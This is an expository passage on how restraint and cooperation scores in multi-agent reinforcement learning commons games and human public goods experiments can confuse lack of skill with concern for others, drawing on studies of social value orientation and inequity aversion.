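The self-interested baseline assumes a competent agent, but agents in training are often far from competent. An agent that harvests badly takes few apples and leaves plenty for the others, as a considerate agent would. An agent that has never learned to clean leaves the river dirty, as a free-rider would, even if its designers gave it an incentive to help others.

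### Three phases of training in the commons game

Twelve agents that Perolat and colleagues trained in the commons game show how bad harvesting can pass for restraint. The learning algorithm made all of an agent's actions random at first, then lowered the share of random actions to one in ten as training went on. Perolat and colleagues divide the training into three phases:

| Phase | Training episodes | What the agents do | The orchard | The group's catch |
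|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïvety | up to about 900 | wander, then learn to head for dense apples | full all episode | close to the highest it will reach |
| Tragedy | from about 900 | harvest as fast as they can | bare after about 500 steps | falls to less than half the starting level |
| Maturity | from about 1,500 | remove one another with the time-out beam | survives the whole episode | recovers to slightly above the starting level |

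In the first phase, the orchard was so dense that agents walking into apples by chance collected nearly as many as they ever would. They also fired the beam less and less, because they had not yet discovered how it could benefit them. The agents had not yet learned to harvest fast, so the orchard stayed full, and to an observer they would have looked restrained and peaceful.

A slow harvester can earn more than a fast one because apples regrow. Suppose a clumsy agent is on the eight-cell patch from earlier, with the growth rates of Harvest. It walks into an apple about once every ten steps while the patch is well stocked, and less often when it is thin. The patch settles at around six apples, usually lasts the episode, and gives the agent about 100 apples in 1,000 steps. A skilled agent that picks an apple every two steps empties the same patch in about 20 steps and gets about 11 apples.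 It can move on to another patch, but twelve such agents soon run out of patches.

In the third phase, the agents began fighting where apples were scarce, and later fired at one another even where apples were plentiful. If every agent is hit ten times in an episode and is out of play for 25 steps each time, each misses a quarter of the episode, and the twelve agents put about as much pressure on the orchard as nine would.

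Agents would look restrained in the first and third phases, both on the sustainability measure and on a score based on last apples. When the orchard stays full, the group collects apples throughout the episode, and agents rarely come across a last apple they could eat. Both scores would fall in the second phase. The agents would seem to start out considerate, turn greedy and then become considerate again, although each was learning to maximise its own reward the whole time.

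The difference suggested earlier for spotting idle agents is a better measure. It is how often an agent eats an adjacent apple in a full patch, minus how often it eats an adjacent apple that is the last in its patch. An agent choosing at random among the game's eight actions steps onto a given neighbouring apple about one time in eight, whether or not it is the last one, so the difference is about 0. The difference would also be about 0 in the third phase if the agents ate whatever they could reach and the orchard survived only because some of them were missing.

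The group's catch is also a poor measure of skill. It was lowest when the agents harvested fastest, so an experimenter who judged skill by reward would conclude that they had become worse at the game than random players. Perolat and colleagues point out that agents can keep getting more skilled while their returns stay flat or fall.

### Populations that preferred an equal split

Lack of skill may also have hidden a preference that McKee and colleagues built into their agents. They trained some populations with an SVO of 45 degrees, which they call prosocial. Agents with this SVO are penalised more the further the split of reward they observe is from equal. In Cleanup these populations earned a mean collective return of 1.1, against −9.9 for selfish populations and 563.8 for altruistic ones. Judged by the state of the river, the prosocial agents were about as unhelpful as the selfish ones.

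They may never have learned to clean. An agent earns nothing from cleaning until it gets back to the orchard, so one exploring at random may never connect cleaning with the reward. Some of McKee and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Mixed populations with an average SVO of 60 degrees had a mean return of 318.5 in Cleanup, with a standard deviation of 335.0. Some evidently did well while others earned almost nothing, as we would expect if learning to clean depended partly on luck. But these populations also differed in how widely their members' SVOs varied, so luck may not explain all of the spread in returns.

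The other possibility is that an equal split of almost nothing already satisfied the preference. The angle depends only on the ratio between an agent's reward and the average reward of the others, so each agent observes 45 degrees whether everyone gets one apple or 100. In both cases, an agent with a 45-degree target has a penalty of zero. It still has an incentive to get apples, because they count towards its reward, but the penalty gives it no extra reason to get the river cleaned. An equal split leaves a 90-degree agent 45 degrees short of its target, and it can reduce its penalty by helping the others to earn more than it does.

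The preference for equality may even have discouraged agents from being the first to clean. While the first cleaner works at the river, the others eat the new apples, so it observes an angle well above 45 degrees and receives a penalty for having less than they do. The harvesters receive a penalty for having more. These penalties disappear only when the agents even out their rewards, for example by taking turns, which is harder to learn than cleaning.

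HarvestPatch gives some support to the preference explanation, because agents there have no cleaning to discover. The 45-degree populations earned 665.9, only a little more than the selfish ones and less than half as much as the altruists, but their equality was 0.97, the highest of any population. They had learned to harvest and shared the harvest almost equally, while depleting the patches. In Cleanup their equality was only 0.54, but a population there earned only about one point in total, so a single apple can change that figure a great deal.

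McKee and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty by testing several values on altruistic populations and keeping the one that gave the highest collective return. A value that suits altruists may be too weak or too strong for agents whose target is an equal split.

Both explanations probably hold to some extent, and further training could show how much each contributes. An experimenter could take agents that already clean, from an altruistic population, and continue training them with an SVO of 45 degrees. If they kept cleaning, the preference would be enough to sustain the behaviour, and the original populations had failed to discover it. If they gradually went back to harvesting, the preference itself would be the cause. A simpler test would be to start episodes with a clean river, so that agents could harvest from the first step and notice the apples running out as the river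 filled with waste.

### Kindness or confusion in public goods experiments

Economists have argued for decades about the same problem in people. In the public goods game described earlier, where each of four players can give or keep 20 units, a selfish player who understands the rules gives nothing, so researchers have commonly taken contributions as a sign of concern for others. People give a lot at first and usually give less in later rounds. Some economists explain this by saying that people are conditional cooperators, who want to match what others give and become disappointed, while others say they are confused learners, who at first think giving will earn them more and find out from their earnings that it doesn't.

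In this game, a selfish player should give 0, the minimum, and a player who wants the most for the group should give all 20. Any mistake therefore makes the first player look more generous and the second more selfish. If everyone chose at random, the average gift would be half the endowment. That is close to the 40 to 50% that Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, observed in games that people played once.

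An experimenter can remove the social motive by replacing the other players with computers, so that contributions benefit no other player. Houser and Kurzban used this control in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* (2002). They attributed about half of all cooperation in their standard game to confusion, with more of it in early rounds than in later ones. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West made a stronger claim in 2016. According to *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions*, a news report on their Oxford experiments, people were just as generous towards computers as towards one another.

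*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a much larger comparison, in which 845 people each played once with humans and once with computers. Participants stated in advance how much they would give for every possible average gift by the others, from 0 to 20 units. On average, they gave 34% of their endowment to groups of people and 30% to groups of computers. Economists usually take giving more when others give more as a sign of fairness. In this study, 76% of participants did so with people, but 69% did so with computers that chose their gifts at random. Only 7% did so with people and gave the computers nothing.

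Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tried to separate the two accounts by changing what people could see. They put 616 participants in fixed groups of four for nine rounds. After each round, some groups saw only their own earnings, some saw only what their groupmates had given, some saw both, and some saw neither. Cooperators need to know what the others gave to be disappointed by it, while confused players need to see their own earnings to learn from them.

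Contributions fell from 49% to 18% of the endowment in the groups that saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% in the groups that saw only the others' contributions. The decline in the latter groups was not significantly faster than in groups that saw nothing. The groups that saw both are the most informative, because anyone who understands the game can work out their earnings from the others' contributions, so showing the earnings as well should make no difference. Yet these groups' contributions fell 1.5 percentage points faster per round than those of groups that saw only the others' contributions. Seeing their earnings might also have made people think more about money, so this does not quite prove that they were learning the rules.

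Participants also played one round with computers before the main game and one after it. In the first, 82% gave something, and the average gift was 41% of the endowment. In the second, the average fell to between 27 and 35%, and it fell most among those who had seen their earnings. At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should decide how much to give based on what the others give. Only 25% correctly answered no. Of those, 69% had given to computers before the main game and 49% did so afterwards, so either the question misses some kinds of confusion or people also give to computers for other reasons. The mistake also cost little, as the average gift to the computers in the first round cost the giver about 12 Swiss centimes.

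Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from 237 published public goods games. Payoff-based learning resembles reinforcement learning, where an agent gives up an action because it has earned little from it. If this account is right, an economist who measures contributions over ten rounds is partly measuring how fast people learn.

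### Replies to the confusion account

Other economists have tried to remove the confusion to see whether cooperation disappears too. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which choices would earn the most for themselves and for the group. This had no statistically significant effect on what they gave or what they expected others to give. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training, including a quiz they had to pass before continuing. Participants then gave significantly more to groups of humans than to groups of computers, and the mix of behaviour types also differed. By Wang and colleagues' own test, only 2.5 to 4% of participants misunderstood the game. They explain the remaining gifts to computers mainly by social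 norms, which people may follow out of habit.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the participants in Wang and colleagues' second experiment failed the comprehension question from the 2016 study even after passing the quiz. The 2016 question was whether the amount a player should give to earn the most depends on what the others give. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a player should give to earn the most when the others have given 30 units between them. Someone could correctly answer zero to that and still get the 2016 question wrong. Strømland and colleagues suggest that such a person may believe that a gift can influence what the others give in the same round. But some people may have misread the 2016 question, since a player's earnings do depend on the others' gifts even though the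 best choice does not.

Wang and colleagues found no significant link between failing the 2016 question and how people behaved. Strømland and colleagues reply that a sample of 72 was too small to detect one. They cite an earlier study of 2,042 people, in which about 40% answered a similar question incorrectly after passing a quiz and behaved differently from the rest.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, briefer training, so the effect of the extra training is unknown. They also report that people misunderstand both which choice is best for themselves and which is best for the group. Someone who wants to help the group but doesn't see that giving helps it will look selfish. How many people make each mistake depends on whether the instructions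 describe the choice as giving to the common project or taking from it.

Longer instructions don't always improve understanding. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that 43.3% of participants understood both sides of the dilemma after short instructions, but only 31.8% did after long ones with numerical examples. Errors don't always inflate cooperation. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compares the standard game with one in which players had little information, and concludes that simple learning cannot produce the decline in contributions that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

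Wang and colleagues answered both letters without conceding. They argue in *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024) that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation, and they make much the same case in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*.

The dispute is therefore open, but both sides agree that people give substantial amounts to computers even after careful training, and somewhat more to other people. They disagree about why people give to computers, which affects how much of the giving to people counts as social. If the gifts to computers come from confusion, subtracting them from gifts to people leaves what people give out of concern for others, about half of the total in Houser and Kurzban's experiment and about a ninth in the one with 845 participants. If they come from a habit of cooperating, the subtraction removes too much. A person with such a habit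 would probably help strangers outside the laboratory too, whereas a confused person would stop giving once the rules became clear.

Struwe and colleagues' main result fits either explanation. They doubled the return on each contributed unit from 0.4 to 0.8, which cut the giver's net loss from 0.6 units to 0.2 and raised the group's gain from 1.6 to 3.2. Contributions did not rise significantly. People weighing the benefit to others against their own loss should have given more, but people who followed a rule such as "give about half", or who had not worked out what the numbers meant, would not have changed. Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, take a middle position after experiments with bots that always cooperate. They conclude that people have a limited prosocial bias that does not always stop them from acting to increase their own profit.

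### Measuring competence separately

For learned agents, a researcher can measure skill in a setting where concern for others plays no part. The simplest one is solo play. Let *R*<sub>solo</sub> be what an agent collects alone, *R*<sub>random</sub> what a randomly moving agent collects on the same map, and *R*<sub>best</sub> the highest return that anyone knows how to get there. A competence score is then

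$$C = \frac{R_{\text{solo}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Suppose a random agent collects 40 apples and the best known route gives 200. An agent that collects 184 scores 0.9, and one that collects 56 scores 0.1. If both take only a few apples when they play in a group of five, the first agent's low harvest needs an explanation, while the second agent probably just harvests badly.

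The map must be one where skill matters. On the small map that Perolat and colleagues used for their lone harvester, doing well takes both speed and restraint. On their large open map, a single agent can't eat all the apples, so solo play there would test how fast an agent gathers but not whether it knows how to keep a stock alive.

Solo play is a useful test of skill in Cleanup only if one agent can clean enough to make apples grow. In *SocialJax*, where that takes at least three agents, even a capable agent would earn nothing alone. A shared reward is more useful there, because if every agent receives the group's total, cleaning is in each agent's interest, and agents that still don't clean probably haven't learned how. But training with a shared reward doesn't reliably show the most that agents can earn, since the SocialJax agents that shared all their reward earned much less than those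 that shared part of it. It is safer to train agents under several reward schemes and use the best result as the standard.

McKee and colleagues' altruistic populations already provide part of this check for the 45-degree ones. They used the same networks and learning algorithm, and they learned to clean. The 45-degree agents' networks could therefore represent a cleaning policy, but this doesn't show that the agents could have learned one from the rewards they received.

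An experimenter can also vary skill directly, as Perolat and colleagues did when they drew Schelling diagrams for agents with a single hidden layer of five units playing against agents with two layers of 32. If an agent's restraint disappears when it gets a larger network or more training, its earlier restraint was probably a lack of skill. Scoring agents at several points in training also helps, since a single score at either episode 500 or episode 3,000 of the commons game would have suggested that the agents harvested sustainably. Random actions left over from training should be switched off before scoring, or an agent will eat some last apples by accident.

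Most of Wang and colleagues' human participants passed one comprehension question and failed another, which suggests testing each skill separately. An agent may harvest a patch perfectly and still not know that cleaning makes apples grow. In that case, its solo score in HarvestPatch does not help explain why it fails to clean in Cleanup.

Solo play can also make a motive look like a lack of skill. An altruistic agent that has spent its training cleaning for others may pick few apples when alone and get a competence score near zero. To check, the researcher could briefly train that agent further on its own reward. If it reaches a selfish agent's harvest in far fewer episodes than a new agent needs, it probably already had most of the skill but had not been using it.

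## Do the scores follow known preferences, and do they agree with one another?

Researchers can't directly observe how much a person cares about others, so they can only compare one measure of a person's prosociality with another. With a trained agent, they can write a preference into the reward and check whether the scores follow it. McKee and colleagues did this, and agents with a higher social value orientation (SVO) scored higher on all four of the study's measures: abstention from endangered apples, distance from other agents, cells cleaned and preparedness.

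### What the built-in preference is

SVO enters the reward through a comparison between what an agent earns, *r<sub>i</sub>*, and what the other players earn on average, written with a bar below. Agents eat apples at different moments, so both quantities are running totals in which older apples count for less. Together they give the reward angle:

$$\theta_i = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

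An agent observes 0° if it earns everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others' average, and 90° if it earns nothing while the others earn something. Its SVO is a target for this angle, and training adjusts its policy to maximise

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\bigl|\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i\bigr| .$$

The weight *w* sets how much a missed target matters. It was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup.

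Suppose an agent in HarvestPatch has a target of 75° and a running total of 3, while its companions average 4. The reward angle is arctan(4/3), about 53°, so the agent is 22° short of its target, or 0.38 radians. The penalty on that step is 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.076 points, and 13 steps at this split cancel the value of one apple. (McKee and colleagues do not state whether the penalty uses degrees or radians. In degrees it would be 4.4 points per step, and apples would hardly matter to the agent.)

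This agent can reach its target if the others' average rises to 11.2 or its own total falls to 1.1. It gives up a point for every apple it leaves, but eating less is probably much easier to learn than nearly tripling everyone else's harvest. The penalty also applies to an agent that is more generous than its target. If an agent eats nothing, its observed angle is 90° once the others have eaten one apple, so the penalty gives it no reason to help them get more. An SVO of 75° is therefore a preference for others to get the larger share, which often leads to helpful behaviour but is not quite the same as wanting them to do well.

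### Four regressions

McKee and colleagues trained 80 mixed populations per game, combining five average SVOs with four amounts of spread and four random seeds. To test the measures, they picked one population per game at random from those that performed well. In both populations, the 30 agents' SVOs came from a normal distribution with a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. Each agent then played about 17 evaluation episodes.

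They then regressed each score on the agent's SVO, with a random effect for each agent because the 17 scores from one agent are not independent. About 95% of the SVOs in such a population lie between 60° and 90°, so the last column of the table compares agents at those two values.

| Score | Coefficient | p-value | Difference between a 90° and a 60° agent, if the coefficient is per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
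| Abstention | 0.0065 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Distance from others | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.15 |
| Cells cleaned | 1.68 | 0.001 | 50 |
| Preparedness (apples in view) | 0.028 | below 0.001 | 0.84 |

The built-in preference also affected how agents divided reward. The reward angles they observed rose by 1.51° per degree of SVO in HarvestPatch and by 2.08° in Cleanup, both with p below 0.001. The angles were still lower than the targets, which McKee and colleagues read as a sign that the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their SVO would suggest. But five agents with targets near 75° can't all meet them, because in any group that earns something, at least one agent earns at least as much as the others' average and so observes an angle of 45° or less.

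McKee and colleagues give no units for the coefficients. Judging by its p-value, the cleaning coefficient of 1.68 is probably per degree. If it were per radian, a 90° agent would clean less than one cell more than a 60° agent. With 30 agents, such a small difference could reach p = 0.001 only if the agents' average counts typically lay within about a third of a cell of the regression line. If the coefficient is per degree, they need only lie within about 19 cells, which is much more plausible.

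The same check casts doubt on the distance coefficient. If it were 0.005 cells per degree, a 90° agent would keep only 0.15 cells farther away than a 60° agent, and the agents' averages would have to lie within a tenth of a cell of the fitted line, which is implausible on a grid of 24 by 26 cells. McKee and colleagues probably rescaled the distance, perhaps to run from 0 to 1, in which case a difference of 0.15 could be large. So we know the direction of this link but not its size.

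The effect on cleaning is substantial. If agents in this population clean about 100 cells each, a 90° agent cleans about 125 and a 60° agent about 75. The effect on abstention, 0.20, is also large, since it is as much as the average agent can lose when a group of five destroys every patch at the start of the episode. The effect on preparedness is small. A 90° agent sees more apples than a 60° agent when it leaves to clean, but the difference is less than one apple in a window of 225 cells.

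We can also use the p-values to estimate roughly how closely each score follows SVO. If we treat the 30 agents' averages as the data, the p-value of 0.001 for cleaning corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. The correlations for abstention and distance are about 0.49 and 0.44. SVO would then account for about a third of the variance between agents in cleaning and about a quarter in abstention. The rest would come from things such as skill, chance, and the roles that agents settled into during training.

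### Limits of the regressions

SVO was assigned at random, so it could not have resulted from an agent's skill or early experience. If the regressions show that agents with higher SVOs clean more, the preference is therefore the likely cause. Studies of people rarely allow this conclusion, because a generous person may also differ from a selfish one in age, income or understanding of the game.

But the sample contained hardly any selfish agents. An SVO of 0° is ten standard deviations below the mean, and even an SVO below 45° would turn up in only about one such population in a thousand. The regressions therefore compare altruistic agents with slightly more altruistic ones. Whether the scores separate altruistic agents from selfish ones is a different question, and the returns of the other mixed populations suggest that a straight line would be a poor guide to it:

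| Average SVO of the population | Collective return, HarvestPatch | Collective return, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 553 | −0.1 |
| 30° | 659 | 2.0 |
| 45° | 764 | 6.3 |
| 60° | 861 | 319 |
| 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

If we extend the line for cleaning down to 45°, it predicts about 50 cells cleaned per agent. But the Cleanup populations that averaged 45° earned about six points in total, so they probably cleaned much less. Agents seem to clean only above some level of concern for others, so those below it could have quite different preferences and all score near zero.

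McKee and colleagues also selected the populations for success, so the reported coefficients apply to populations in which learning had worked. This suited their aim of finding out how diverse populations solve these dilemmas, but it matters for validating the scores. In a population where nobody learned to clean, every agent would score about zero whatever its SVO, and the cleaning coefficient would be near zero too.

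With one population per game, chance events during training could also have shaped the result. Suppose an 85° agent happens to discover cleaning early, and the others adapt by staying in the orchard. The regression would then show a link between SVO and cleaning that partly reflects this accident. With another seed, the early cleaner might have been a 65° agent. The random effect for each agent does not correct for this, because it accounts for differences between agents, not between populations. McKee and colleagues had trained three other populations with the same average and spread in each game, and could have repeated the regressions on them.

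The abstention result also has a simpler explanation than care for the stock. An agent with a high SVO wants a small share of the reward, so it may eat less. Suppose agents A and B both eat whatever apple is nearest, and one apple in 25 is the last in its patch. A has an SVO of 60° and eats 100 apples, 4 of them endangered. B has an SVO close to 90° and eats 25 apples, one of them endangered. With ten patches, and with the endangered apples eaten halfway through the episode on average, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.95 by the formula in the section on abstention. This gap of 0.15 is three quarters of the difference in the table, although neither agent ever spared a last apple. B does want a smaller share of the reward, but its higher score doesn't show that it protects patches for anyone.

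McKee and colleagues controlled for trips to the river when they tested preparedness, but they report no control for how much agents ate. Adding the number of apples eaten to the regression would show whether agents with a higher SVO avoid endangered apples in particular.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) later studied a wider range of preferences in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained agents with SVOs of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, along with groups of purely selfish agents for comparison, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. In their two-player games, agents collect green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When the agents meet, their inventories determine their payoffs.

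The selfish agents all collected similar mixtures, whereas the other agents' mixtures varied with SVO. (The paper states that the ratio of red to green rose with SVO and calls this more altruistic, so it presumably has the ratio reversed.) In a five-player game, agents with low SVOs ate mushrooms that reward only the eater, and some that destroy other mushrooms. Agents with high SVOs ate more of the mushrooms that reward the other players.

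Madhushani and colleagues used a different reward, which adds the agent's own reward and the others' average with weights that depend on the angle:

$$\hat{r}_i = r_i\cos\theta_i + \bar{r}_{-i}\sin\theta_i$$

This is closer to wanting others to do well, because every extra point for a companion counts. It also lets us calculate when the preference should change behaviour. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when θ is above 34°, where 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ is greater than 5 cos θ. Against a defector, it is better above 14°, where 5 sin θ is greater than cos θ + sin θ.

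An agent should therefore always cooperate if its SVO is above 34° and always defect if it is below 14°. This fits the finding that the agents in this game either cooperated or defected whatever their partner did. But agents at 35° and 75° should then behave alike, while agents at 10° and 35° should behave in opposite ways. Even a perfect measure of cooperation would show only where an agent's SVO lies relative to these thresholds.

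### From the score back to the preference

The regressions estimate how an agent with a known preference is likely to score. Inferring an unfamiliar agent's preference from its score is a different problem, and the answer depends on which kinds of agents might have produced that score.

Suppose we have a pool of agents of three types, and we call an abstention score above 0.95 high and a count of more than 80 cleaned cells high. The numbers are invented:

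| Type of agent | Share of the pool | Chance of a high abstention score | Chance of a high cleaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial and skilled | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Selfish and skilled | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Unskilled | 20% | 80% | 1% |

In this pool, skilled prosocial agents are four and a half times as likely as skilled selfish ones to get a high abstention score, so the score follows the preference closely. Yet if we pick an agent with a high score, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is prosocial as

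$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.09}{0.39} \approx 23\% .$$

Most high scorers are unskilled agents that rarely eat anything, or selfish agents that benefited from sparing the last apples. If 90% of the pool were prosocial, 5% selfish and 5% unskilled, the same score would imply a 94% probability that an agent is prosocial. The populations that McKee and colleagues tested resemble this second pool. Their regressions describe how scores vary among agents that already strongly favour others. They don't estimate how often selfish or unskilled agents score high, and the calculation needs those rates.

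A high cleaning score is better evidence, because an unskilled agent hardly ever gets one. In the original pool, it raises the probability that the agent is prosocial to 45%. If an agent scores high on both measures, and the two scores are independent within each type, the probability rises to 78%. Each score rules out agents that the other does not, which is the main reason to get both scores for the same agent and check whether they agree.

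### Agreement between the two games

McKee and colleagues trained separate populations for the two games, so no agent has a score for both restraint and cleaning. They also do not report how the two scores within a game relate to each other, for example whether agents that spare endangered apples also keep their distance.

Abstention and distance can both follow SVO and still rank agents very differently, so we can't infer from their correlations with SVO whether they agree with each other. If those correlations are about 0.49 and 0.44, as estimated above, and nothing else connects the two scores, their correlation with each other is only about 0.2. Other connections could move it anywhere from about −0.6 to almost 1.

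The table of returns gives some evidence about whole populations. In HarvestPatch, returns rose steadily with average SVO. In Cleanup, they stayed near zero up to 45° and then rose sharply, so a moderate concern for others was reflected in returns only in HarvestPatch.

Hughes and colleagues tested two other built-in preferences in both Harvest and Cleanup. They started from a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike being behind differently from being ahead. In a group of *N* players, player *i* gets

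$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0) .$$

The number α measures aversion to being behind, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β measures aversion to being ahead, which they compare to guilt. The rewards are again running totals, and each agent can see everyone's. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose an agent has 4 points while its companions have 2, 2, 2 and 10. With these values, being 6 points behind one companion reduces its reward by 7.5, while being ahead of the other three by 6 points in total reduces it by only 0.075.

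| Built-in preference | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead | Much more cleaning and a much higher collective return | A small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Aversion to being behind | No improvement | A large improvement, even when only one agent in five has it |

The preference that made agents good at cleaning hardly improved their harvesting, and the preference that protected the orchard in Harvest did not help keep the river clean in Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to what each game lets an agent learn. In Cleanup, cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to narrow its lead. In Harvest, whether an agent is ahead at a given moment depends on where the apples happen to be, which changes quickly, so the penalty for being ahead is a poor guide to which apples to leave.

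An agent averse to being behind can close the gap by fining the agents ahead of it. In Harvest, those are the agents eating fastest, so the fines arrive when and where the overharvesting happens, and the others learn to hold back. In Cleanup, fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive. To check that timing mattered, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality, and found that aversion to being ahead no longer helped in Cleanup and aversion to being behind no longer produced effective policing in Harvest.

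They also argue on theoretical grounds that aversion to being ahead needs several cooperators to begin with. Suppose that in the short run each cooperator earns *c* and each defector earns a higher amount, *d*. If a share *x* of the group cooperates, a defector is ahead of the group's average by *x*(*d* − *c*). If its aversion takes away *a* points for every point it is ahead, it is left with *d* − *ax*(*d* − *c*). Cooperating is better once *x* is greater than 1/*a*. With *a* = 2, more than half the group has to cooperate, and with *a* below 1 the aversion is never strong enough. (β is small, but the penalty applies on every step until the gap fades, so *a*, the total, can exceed 1.) Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Unlike aversion to being ahead, policing needs defectors to target.

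These results make it harder to treat restraint as a sign of a preference. In a Harvest group with one agent that dislikes being behind, the other four are selfish learners who presumably hold back to avoid fines. Hughes and colleagues report results for the whole group, but a score for each agent would probably have credited those four with restraint, even though the only agent with a built-in social preference was the one firing the beam. The group also lost so much reward to fines that its collective return was much lower than the number of apples it ate.

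The two aversions also led to opposite actions in three smaller games. Two agents were in separate rooms with apples, and one could press a button. Depending on the game, the button gave away that agent's remaining apples, created extra apples for the other agent, or removed the other agent's apples. Selfish agents had no reason to press it and didn't. Agents averse to being ahead gave apples, even when this left them with fewer. Agents averse to being behind removed apples from a richer agent, though they gained nothing by it. So aversion to being ahead led to giving in the button games and cleaning in Cleanup, but to little extra restraint in Harvest.

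### Agreement in people

Psychologists usually measure SVO in people by asking them to choose between ways of dividing money or points with someone else. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. With that correlation, guessing that people with above-average SVO cooperate more than average, and the rest less, would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Guessing SVO from cooperation would be no more accurate.

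The correlation with SVO was 0.39 when participants were not paid and 0.23 when they were. Generous choices cost participants nothing when no money is at stake, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to behaviour with consequences. The correlation was 0.29 in games where people give to a common pool, as in Cleanup, and 0.22 in games where they take from one, as in Harvest, so restraint seems to follow SVO a little less closely than contribution does.

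SVO may also affect cooperation through what people expect of others. Pletzer et al. (2018) discuss the possibility that people who care more about others expect more cooperation from them, and cooperate partly for that reason. If so, someone who cares about others but expects them not to cooperate might give as little as a selfish person.

*Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2017) directly compared giving with refraining from taking. In one version of the game, each of four people had 20 tokens and could contribute them to an empty pool. In the other, the pool started with 80 tokens and each person could withdraw up to 20. Both versions used the payoffs from the public goods example in the first section. The two games are the same for a player who cares only about the final division of money.

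Gächter and colleagues found that among 288 people who played once, the pool ended up with an average of 32.6 tokens when cooperating meant giving and 23.8 (27% fewer) when it meant refraining from taking. They also asked people in advance what they would do for each possible average choice by the others. In the giving game, 64% cooperated more when others did and 17% would never cooperate, compared with 42% and 28% in the refraining game. Earlier experiments had produced mixed results. When the researchers drew new groups at random from their data 1,000 times, cooperation was lower in the refraining game in only 70% of the simulated experiments.

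Different people played the two versions, so the study doesn't show whether the same individuals would be the most generous in both. It does show that behaviour can differ by type of game even when the incentives are identical, so scores for restraint and contribution are not on a common scale. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021) also concludes that people don't necessarily treat the two kinds of dilemma alike just because they are formally equivalent.

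When Gächter and colleagues let players in fixed groups punish one another, people punished selfish behaviour more severely in the refraining game, and the gap between the games disappeared, with 43.1 and 44.1 tokens in the pool. Similarly, fines increased restraint among the agents in Harvest much more than the agents' dislike of being ahead did. The similarity may be superficial, because the designers had given those agents a strong reason to fine.

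Broader traits do not predict behaviour equally well across games either. Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, combined 21 personality traits into four general tendencies and related them to behaviour in paid games. Unconditional concern for others predicted how much people entrusted to a stranger, although it explained only 1.7% of the variation, and it did not significantly predict contributions to a public good. The belief that other people are prosocial predicted those contributions better, explaining 1.8% of the variation.

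These differences between games are weak evidence, as Popov and Thielmann acknowledge. Each person played only one game, each main test had roughly 300 to 375 usable participants, and few of the differences between correlations were statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis found that traits such as altruism do predict contributions to public goods. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) also found only partial support for the links they expected, and question whether every mixed-motive game creates a conflict between self-interest and concern for others.

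Studies of the same people in several games report more agreement. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (2017) studied more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and concludes that cooperative behaviour is stable across settings and over time. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* (2023) put the same participants in ten situations involving generosity, trust, fairness and free-riding, among other things. People tended to behave consistently, and the different kinds of cooperation were correlated.

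Agents can have a stable general tendency towards prosocial behaviour even if their scores in any two games agree only weakly. If the tendency correlates at 0.5 with behaviour in each game, and nothing else links the games, behaviour in one correlates with behaviour in the other at only 0.25. An average over ten games would measure the tendency much better than a score from one. If the same agents had played both of McKee and colleagues' games, that would have been a modest start towards such an average.

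Repeated play in fixed groups can hide the tendency further. Nielsen and Pfattheicher (2024), in *Separating individual and group-level cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, analysed ten datasets with 4,556 people in 1,003 groups. From about the fifth round on, the group a person was in typically accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in contributions. Opportunities to punish increased this share.

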